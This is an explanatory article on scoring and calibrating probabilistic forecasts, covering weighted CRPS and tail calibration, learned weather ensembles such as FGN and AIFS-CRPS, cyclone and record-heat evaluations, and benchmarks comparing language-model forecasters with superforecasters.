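To focus on winds above 100 km/h, an evaluator can set w(x) to 1 above 100 and 0 below. Each threshold still contributes a Brier score, so the total remains proper. A forecaster who gave a high chance of winds above 100 km/h still gets a penalty if the day is calm. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this score ranked the forecasters correctly again when it counted only the thresholds above 1.64, the start of the highest 5%. The ideal forecaster scored 0.018, the base-rate forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The score also put the more flexible inflation model back ahead of the simpler one.

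If all the weight is above a threshold, forecasts that differ only below it get the same score, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding the ordinary CRPS makes it strictly proper.

Weighting a score is useful for stating which outcomes matter to a user, but it doesn't add information about extremes. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to exceeding it wins, just as with the rare disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, where extreme values are relatively common. They compared a bell curve, whose tail is too light, with an equal mixture of the bell curve and the true distribution. The mixture is better under every proper rule in the long run, but as they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted CRPS picked it less often and the bell curve more often.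 In general, they found that weighted scores were little better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster was better.

### Tail calibration

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable about extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a version of the unfocused forecaster, whose mistakes balance overall but not in the tail. In the original simulation, outcomes exceed a certain high level 1% of the time, but the unfocused forecaster gives this an average probability of about 1.8%.

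Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a definition with two conditions for a chosen threshold t:

- **Occurrence:** outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts say on average.
- **Severity:** when an outcome does exceed t, it follows the part of the forecast distribution above t. Evaluators can check this with a PIT histogram that uses only that part of each forecast.

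Both conditions are necessary, because a forecaster could describe the severity of gales perfectly while predicting them ten times too often. When Wessel and colleagues trained models to meet the severity condition alone, the forecasts became much worse by every other measure, a result similar to the forecaster's dilemma.

Their main experiment used forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second. They tested three kinds of model that correct the output of a physics-based ensemble: a simple formula for the centre and spread of a bell curve cut off at zero, a neural network that outputs the same kind of curve, and a generative network that produces 250 possible wind speeds.

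All three had poor tail calibration when trained on the ordinary CRPS. The most worrying result for high-stakes use came when Wessel and colleagues trained the curve-producing neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, so a developer who checked only those measures could not have known which were fairly well calibrated for strong winds and which were badly wrong.

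Wessel and colleagues then added either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training loss. The table shows how results on later data changed compared with training on the CRPS alone.

| Model | Added penalty | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Tail miscalibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
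| Simple formula | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Curve-producing network | Tail miscalibration | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Curve-producing network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

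The formula's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but from a small starting value, and its tail calibration improved by more in absolute terms. Still, the weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, since it nearly halved the tail error in all three models while barely worsening their CRPS. It is unknown whether this would work for true disasters. Winds above the threshold occurred often enough to learn from, but Wessel and colleagues had too little data to study much higher ones.

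### How much does the choice matter in practice?

*ScoringBench* compares 51 models on 101 datasets, using scores that include the CRPS, interval scores and weighted scores. Many of the models are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table from its example rows. The rankings changed with the score. But the differences among the leading models under the CRPS were negligible, while the foundation models beat older methods by a wide margin. So the choice of score mattered most in this benchmark when comparing models that performed similarly.

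Training a model on the score used to test it doesn't guarantee the best result either. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) further trained copies of a tabular foundation model on different scores. Some copies did worse on their own training score than copies trained on another score. They suggest treating the training score as a setting to tune and choosing the test score to suit the decision.

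They also give an example of why that choice matters. Model A is always wrong by 0.1. Model B is exactly right except in one-fifteenth of cases, where it is wrong by 2. A is slightly better on average absolute error (0.10 against 0.13) and much better on average squared error (0.01 against 0.27). B is much better if errors are raised to the power 0.2, which makes large errors count for little more than small ones. That last score would be a terrible choice if an error of 2 meant a flooded town.

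Some researchers want scores to reflect decisions more directly. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) starts from the fact that the Brier score can rate a wrong classification above a right one. The score here is the sum of the squared errors over three classes, and lower is better. A forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% scores 0.653 if the first class is correct. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% scores 0.520 if the second class is correct, although its top answer was wrong.

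The remedy is to add a fixed penalty whenever the top answer is wrong. Ahmadian calculates how large the penalty must be for every right answer to score better than every wrong one. With k classes, the worst score for a right answer approaches (k − 1)/k, when the forecast is spread almost evenly. The best score for a wrong answer approaches 1/2, when the forecast is split almost equally between the right class and one other. Any penalty larger than the difference between these two scores is enough. For three classes the difference is 0.17, a quarter of the penalty in an earlier proposal. The new score is still strictly proper if a fixed rule breaks ties. If ties count as right answers, a forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving every class the same probability.

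The original ranking probably didn't need a remedy. The forecast with the wrong top class gave 49% to the correct class, while the forecast with the right top class gave it only 34%. A penalty for wrong top answers suits a user who must act on the most likely class, but not a doctor who should order a test at a 5% chance of cancer. Ahmadian's experiments don't settle the question. With ten classes, larger penalties tended to select more accurate classifiers, but the effect was indistinguishable from noise, and it did not appear with 47 classes.

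## How are learned models trained and tested with these scores?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until its average loss on past examples is low. The trained model is often miscalibrated even when the loss is a proper score. A proper score guarantees that the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss over all the cases the model could be given. But training lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples, which a large network can fit almost perfectly.

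### Why classifiers become overconfident

Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, another name for the average logarithmic score. A network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the class's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Suppose a network already gives the right class the highest logit on every training example. Its loss per example is 0.11 if it gives the right class 90%, and 0.01 if it gives 99%. Doubling all the logits moves the probabilities towards 0% and 100%, which lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps making the logits larger, even though the network gets no better at telling the classes apart.

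The network makes mistakes on new cases. If it is right 90% of the time in a two-class problem but always assigns its answer a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.47. If it assigned 90% instead, its average loss would be 0.33.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but much more overconfident. During training, the logarithmic score on new images could get worse while the error rate was still falling. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number T. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on examples they kept out of training. In a two-class problem, a T of 2.1 turns 99% into 90% and 80% into 66%. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But if a model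 is overconfident about one hospital's scans and underconfident about another's, no single T can correct both.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) later found that some of the most accurate newer image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, and that the networks' design mattered as well as their size and the amount of training data. Overconfidence is therefore a common result of training, but high accuracy does not make it inevitable. In more recent work that also varies the training score, Landsgesell and colleagues argue that choosing the score is part of specifying the model, because with limited data two strictly proper scores can lead a network to learn different distributions.

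Another remedy is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If two networks give the right answer 90% and 50%, their logarithmic scores average 0.40, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores a better 0.36. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the networks' average score, and averaging helps most when the networks disagree. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that ensembling reduces errors due to the randomness of training. Errors due to too little data, an unsuitable type of model or changed conditions need other remedies, so a deep ensemble still needs a calibration check.

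### From one weather forecast to many

The first learned weather models produced a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean of several possible weather maps is blurred. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 100 km/h winds to either of two towns and will leave the other calm. A forecast that puts the storm in one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 20,000 if it is wrong, for an average of 10,000. A forecast of 50 km/h in both towns always has a total squared error of 5,000. Training therefore favours the second forecast, although neither town will have 50 km/h winds.

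Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) avoids this blur by using diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) calls GenCast the first learned model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But GenCast needs several passes through the network for each 12-hour step of the forecast.

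Their own model, FGN (short for functional generative network), needs only one pass per step and learns directly from the CRPS. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the two most recent states of the atmosphere, six hours apart. Each state has 84 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for every point on a global grid with a spacing of about 28 km.
2. The computer draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve and feeds them into every layer of the network. There they rescale the network's internal signals in the same way all over the globe, as if someone had slightly changed its weights.
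3. The network outputs the weather six hours later. A new draw of 32 numbers gives a different version of that weather.
4. In training, the network makes two versions for each example. The computer calculates the fair CRPS of this two-member ensemble for every variable and location, and takes a weighted average.
5. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect this loss, and changes the weights to lower it. This is possible because the random numbers stay fixed during the calculation.
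6. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as its next input and draws new random numbers. Late in training, it practises on sequences of up to eight steps, or two days.

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome falls between them. Otherwise, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. If the members are 18°C and 20°C and the outcome is 23°C, the loss is 3°C. A forecaster choosing both values by hand could get zero loss by pairing −1,000°C with 1,000°C. The network can't guarantee such a pair, because it generates each member from separate random numbers. If it produced −1,000°C half the time and 1,000°C the other half, both members would be on the same side in half of all pairs, with a loss of about 1,000°C. To get a low average loss, the network has to turn the random numbers into a realistic range of temperatures.

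DeepMind trained four such networks separately, so FGN is also a deep ensemble. Each network produces 14 of the 56 members used in the main tests. The random numbers represent uncertainty about the weather, and the differences between networks represent uncertainty about how to model it.

### The "almost fair" loss

ECMWF had published a similar method six months earlier in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). It also feeds noise into a network and trains the network on small ensembles, but it draws separate noise for each point of the network's internal grid.

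Lang and colleagues found a flaw in the fair CRPS as a training loss. If every member but one exactly matches the outcome, the last member can take any value without affecting the score. Suppose the observed temperature is 20°C and two members forecast 20°C and 60°C. The loss is their average distance from the outcome (20°C) minus half the distance between them (also 20°C), which is zero. Exact matches would be rare with precise arithmetic, but they are more likely with the heavily rounded numbers that developers often use in training to save computing.

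The "almost fair" CRPS is 95% fair CRPS and 5% plain CRPS. In the example, the fair CRPS is zero and the plain CRPS is 10°C, so the almost fair loss is 0.5°C, and training can correct the stray member. But this loss keeps a small part of the plain score's bias towards narrow ensembles.

Lang and colleagues trained the model on 1979–2017 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, then adjusted it on ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2023. They compared its forecasts from February to September 2024 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 members for each. For most variables above the surface, the model's scores, including the CRPS, were 5–20% better. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range. Its forecasts high in the atmosphere were often worse, probably because the training loss gave those levels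 little weight.

AIFS-CRPS did less well on spread. In a calibrated ensemble, the typical spread should roughly equal the typical error of the ensemble's mean, so forecasters check whether their ratio is close to 1. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables, and for one standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, its spread matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did. Lang and colleagues suspect the starting conditions caused this, because they included disturbances that ECMWF adds to widen its physics-based ensemble. The learned model had smaller errors and probably didn't need them. ECMWF has run a learned ensemble of this kind operationally since 2025.

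FGN's main test compared its forecasts for 2023 with those from a version of GenCast that DeepMind had adjusted for operational use. FGN's training data ran to the end of 2022. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), by 6.5% on average and 18% at most. Its ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1 throughout the 15 days, while GenCast's was slightly worse for the first five to seven days. FGN also produced a forecast eight times faster. Its 6.5% gain can't be compared directly with AIFS-CRPS's 5–20%, because GenCast was a stronger baseline than the physics-based ensemble used to test AIFS-CRPS.

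### What a loss at each location can teach

Both training losses score each location separately, so forecasts that differ only in how the locations vary together get the same loss, as with the two nights of frost. Alet and colleagues point out that independent models, one per location, could each minimise their own CRPS without capturing any of the links between places. Together they could give excellent probabilities for each town and still produce maps with rain scattered in impossible patterns.

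So something other than the loss has to encourage realistic patterns, and in FGN it is probably the network's design. A single forecast step has about 87 million output values, but for a given starting state only 32 random numbers can vary them, and changing any one of those numbers affects the whole globe. Alet and colleagues speculate, without claiming a guarantee, that under this constraint the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how the locations vary together.

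They tested the patterns by averaging each forecast over regions from 120 km to 3,828 km wide and calculating the CRPS of the regional averages. This reveals errors that the separate scores miss. If an ensemble varies independently at neighbouring places, its local deviations cancel out in the average and its regional forecasts are too narrow. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maximums. FGN also did better on wind speed, which depends on both the east–west and north–south components of the wind.

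A smaller, single-network version of FGN that trained on only one step at a time still beat GenCast on nearly every measure, so training on sequences of steps doesn't explain the result. Such training could still provide some indirect information about patterns, since an unrealistic map leads to worse local forecasts later.

Some maps of humidity high in the atmosphere had faint honeycomb shapes that matched the network's internal grid. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, forcing false links between nearby places. One of the networks also produced unstable forecasts during development. The developers found the fault by measuring how much its forecasts varied at each spatial scale, from local to global, and retrained it from a different random start. Average scores at each location are therefore not enough to approve a model that people will use to forecast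 regional floods or power shortages.

### Forecasting cyclones

A cyclone is a joint pattern across many locations, because its centre is a point of lower pressure than its surroundings and its size depends on winds over a wide region. A 28 km grid also smooths out the strongest winds, so earlier learned models tended to predict storms that were too weak.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) extended FGN to deal with this by adding maps to the network's output. The maps show where a cyclone's centre is likely to be and, near the centre, its maximum wind and size. This turns a property of the whole storm into a number at a location, which the CRPS can score. The researchers trained the network on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

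The main test covered cyclones worldwide in 2023 and 2024, and further tests covered the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. For each test year, DeepMind retrained the model using only data from before that year. Five days ahead, the model's average position error was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, its average error in maximum wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model.

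Its probabilities also improved, with a CRPS for wind speed less than half that of GenCast or ECMWF's ensemble at many lead times. The spread of its storm tracks matched their errors well, but its wind-speed forecasts were slightly too narrow. Its probabilities of damaging winds at particular places were generally well calibrated, though slightly overconfident for the strongest winds, which do the most damage.

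The model also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. One measure of success is the number of correct predictions divided by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The best operational models scored just under 0.3, and DeepMind's reached 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct prediction.

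Larger ensembles help users who act on small probabilities. With 50 members, the smallest raw probability above zero is 2%, which is of little use to someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%. For such a user, a 1,000-member forecast made seven days ahead was more useful than a 50-member forecast made five days ahead.

The US National Hurricane Center used the model's forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic season. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports that the model performed very well in real time. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model helped the center forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and landfall in Jamaica. For the 2026 season, DeepMind increased the ensemble to 1,000 members. The model forecast Hurricane Isaias's path well, but one season has too few storms to show whether its probabilities of 1%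 or less are reliable.

The model works best when combined with others. When Alet and colleagues simulated adding it to the center's blends of existing models, the blends' average error fell by 28% for tracks and 6% for wind speed. Its errors were only modestly correlated with those of the physics-based models, so averaging cancelled some of them out.

### Record-breaking weather

Learned models may do worst on weather absent from their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), published in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the models had trained. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records,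 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

One study compared three learned models that each give a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were mostly more accurate over all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near it.

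Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that scoring only the records that occurred raises the forecaster's dilemma, so they repeated the test for one learned model on cases where both it and HRES had predicted a record. HRES still did better. They also expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same historical data.

Two replies appeared in October 2026. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which the original study's lead author co-wrote, compared HRES with three learned models on forecasts for 2022. The table shows its results for heat records, scaled to 100 observed records and averaged over lead times from one to ten days.

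| Model | Records predicted | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES detected the most records but raised by far the most false alarms. It generally scored best when Biegert and colleagues evaluated only the observed records, which ignores false alarms. Under a weighted squared error that counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

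HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but issued 114 more warnings. By the cost-loss calculation, HRES is better for someone who acts on every warning if acting costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents. Above that threshold, Aurora is better. For a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, the cost may well be below the threshold.

Biegert and colleagues also found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind, and that the differences in score came mainly from miscalibration. An earlier comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated each model's forecasts into probabilities before scoring them and found that the learned models were generally more informative.

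The miscalibration comes partly from asking for a single number. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of a record is 31%, but a model trained on squared error will forecast 37°C and never predict a record. A single physics-based run is more like a random draw from the distribution. It would predict records about as often as they happen, but its average squared error would be twice the model's.

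### Testing the ensembles on records

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ensembles with ensembles. It tests operational versions of GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a recalibrated version of it, using land temperatures in 2022. The table gives results for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last column, which covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

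| Ensemble | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, heat records | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 25% better | 24% better | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 17% better | 21% better | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, recalibrated | 14% better | 14% better | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | (baseline) | (baseline) | 1.48 | 39–45% |

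The learned ensembles did best on both proper scores, and their probabilities of a record were close to the observed frequency. The raw physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of records, and the recalibrated one overestimated it. The last column is less informative because it covers only records that occurred, which favours wide forecasts. By that measure, the recalibrated ensemble appears as good as FGN.

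Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee the good calibration for extremes that FGN showed. In the British wind-speed experiment described earlier, models trained on the CRPS had poor tail calibration. The two results concern different variables and kinds of model, so good calibration for heat doesn't establish good calibration for wind.

The choice of data used as the "truth" also affected the ranking. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead than either learned model. They then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's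 was 7% better. At three and a half days, the gains were 19% and 16%. The station results support the main result, but the gains are smaller. About half of the stations' records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, which matters to anyone planning for the worst case.

Wessel and colleagues make a persuasive case that probabilistic models can forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022. Their evidence covers only one variable and one year, and DeepMind had used 2022 to guide its design choices for FGN, which may have helped FGN slightly. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. The study doesn't rule out the soft ceiling that Zhang and colleagues described, or show whether learned models can forecast unprecedented rainfall or cyclones, for which there are far fewer test cases.

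## How well do language models forecast world events, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Developers can check a weather model against millions of past observations, but they have far fewer elections, wars and court rulings to test a language model on. Someone also has to choose the questions and decide how each one turned out. The model's training data may already contain the answers.

### How a language-model forecaster works

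A language model learns from text that ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff, so it needs a way to find out what has happened since. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs 65 simple bots that share one set of instructions but mostly use different language models. Metaculus describes the procedure:

1. The bot searches the internet for recent news about the question.
2. It gives the language model the question, the rules for settling it, the date and a summary of the search results.
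3. The model writes down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It then gives a probability. The instructions add that the world changes slowly most of the time.
4. The bot repeats step 3 five times and combines the answers.

If the five answers are 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, and the bot takes the median, it submits 7%, so the 30% answer has little effect. As with a weather ensemble, more runs can't correct a mistake they all share, such as misreading the rules.

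Stronger systems do more research. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots also recalibrate their forecasts and limit them to a set range. Metaculus estimates that a good surrounding system improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A forecasting score therefore measures the whole system, and someone who asks the model alone the same question may get a worse answer.

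### How the two main tests keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the current price or crowd forecast serves as a probability.

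Entrants answer different questions at different times, so ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, the adjusted score is

(p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where p is the forecaster's probability, m is the market price on the day the forecast is due, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 25% when the price is 40% gets −0.0975 if the event doesn't happen and 0.2025 if it does. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market. Dividing by the market's score would make the result improper, as with skill scores, but subtracting it does no harm, because the forecaster's report cannot change it.

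Data questions have no market price. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains, ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the entrants' results, using the model

Brier score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error.

Here aᵢ measures the forecaster and dⱼ the difficulty of the question. The adjusted score is the Brier score minus dⱼ.

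The public leaderboard converts the average into an index, (1 − √S) × 100, where S is the average adjusted score plus a constant for the typical difficulty. Forecasting 50% on every question gives about 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) first described this index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index amounts to absolute error, which rewards forecasts of 0% or 100% even when the forecaster is less certain. The institute averages hundreds of questions before taking the square root, so the index ranks entrants in the same order as the average score.

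Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it chooses for their past results. Its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. This is the difference between their logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100, with the sign arranged so that a positive number means the bots did better. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots get −9.5.

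### The record on ForecastBench

In early March 2026 superforecasters still led ForecastBench, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 against 0.103 for the best AI systems. Kučinskas and his co-authors extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in the first half of 2027.

About four months later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leader, Cassi's system, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system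 to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. Their record covers 57 resolved market questions and 521 data questions. The newer AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

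Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The July result supports parity with the median of individual forecasts made once, a lower standard than parity with a team that confers and revises.

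### The record on Metaculus

Metaculus's comparison is smaller but uses fresh human forecasts. In spring 2026, ten Pros and 173 bots answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it took the median of those bots' probabilities and the median of the Pros' probabilities. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
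|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means they assigned about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer, and the interval in the last row is an approximation based on that p-value.

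In spring, according to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins had larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, although there were too few questions of each type to support firm conclusions. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and comments, so their individual results partly reflect teamwork.

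Combining forecasts from more bots doesn't necessarily produce a better score. In the summer, the median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made it less accurate.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the bots and the Pros were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur about 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good, and the same data would also be unsurprising if one team were truly a few points better. With results as noisy as the summer's, a true 5-point lead for the Pros would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time.

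Showing that two forecasters are practically equal takes a different test. The evaluator chooses in advance the largest gap too small to matter and checks whether the whole interval lies within it. If that gap were 5 points, the spring result would narrowly pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer average is closer to zero. The large improvement since 2025 is much better established than equality, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

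The same caution applies to ForecastBench. A p-value of 0.14 is too weak to show that a system is worse than superforecasters, but it is also little evidence that the two are equal. The institute's wording, "likely reached parity", is about the strongest claim the results can support.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

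The Cup is weaker evidence than its title suggests, because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It also rewards those who are closest to the right answer for longest, which favors a program that can reread the news every hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup results do show that a cheap bot can beat hundreds of interested people over four months.

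### Accuracy and calibration in 2026 models

These contests show which forecasters are more accurate, but not whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The company FutureSearch has published results that measure accuracy and calibration separately, using 1,417 questions about events that had already happened. The systems researched each question in an archive of older web pages. The table shows the scores from April 2026 and uses the earlier names for Murphy's terms.

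| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The terms imply that a base-rate forecast would have scored about 0.20, so every system could distinguish likely events from unlikely ones to some extent. Grok ranked second on calibration, ahead of Opus, but had the worst Brier score because it was the worst at making that distinction.

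Miscalibration of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and 0.002 to a gap of about 4.5. Some of this miscalibration is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show roughly 0.001 with ten bins and this many questions. Perfect recalibration would improve Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.129, but Grok's only from 0.165 to 0.162. Most of the difference between the systems came from what they could find out and infer.

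More recent models do better. On a later set of 2,386 questions, which FutureSearch ran from June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 0.132. FutureSearch designed both tests and ranks its own system first on both, so that lead needs to be confirmed on tests designed by others. The calibration figures are also averages over all kinds of question, so they don't show whether a system is overconfident about wars and underconfident about elections. They are of very little use for judging forecasts of 1%, which matter most for rare disasters.

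### Years ahead, and "what if"

Most of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Five-year forecasts take five years to check, and good AI forecasters haven't existed for that long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over such periods, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

Conditional questions are another weakness for AI systems. For example, a government may want to know how likely a recession is if it raises tariffs, and how likely if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement and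 were preparing a new test.

These forecasts are difficult to score because, if the government raises tariffs, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal what the policy causes, because a government may raise tariffs when the economy is already weak. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the forecast with what happens, though success in forecasting a game may not carry over to economic policy.

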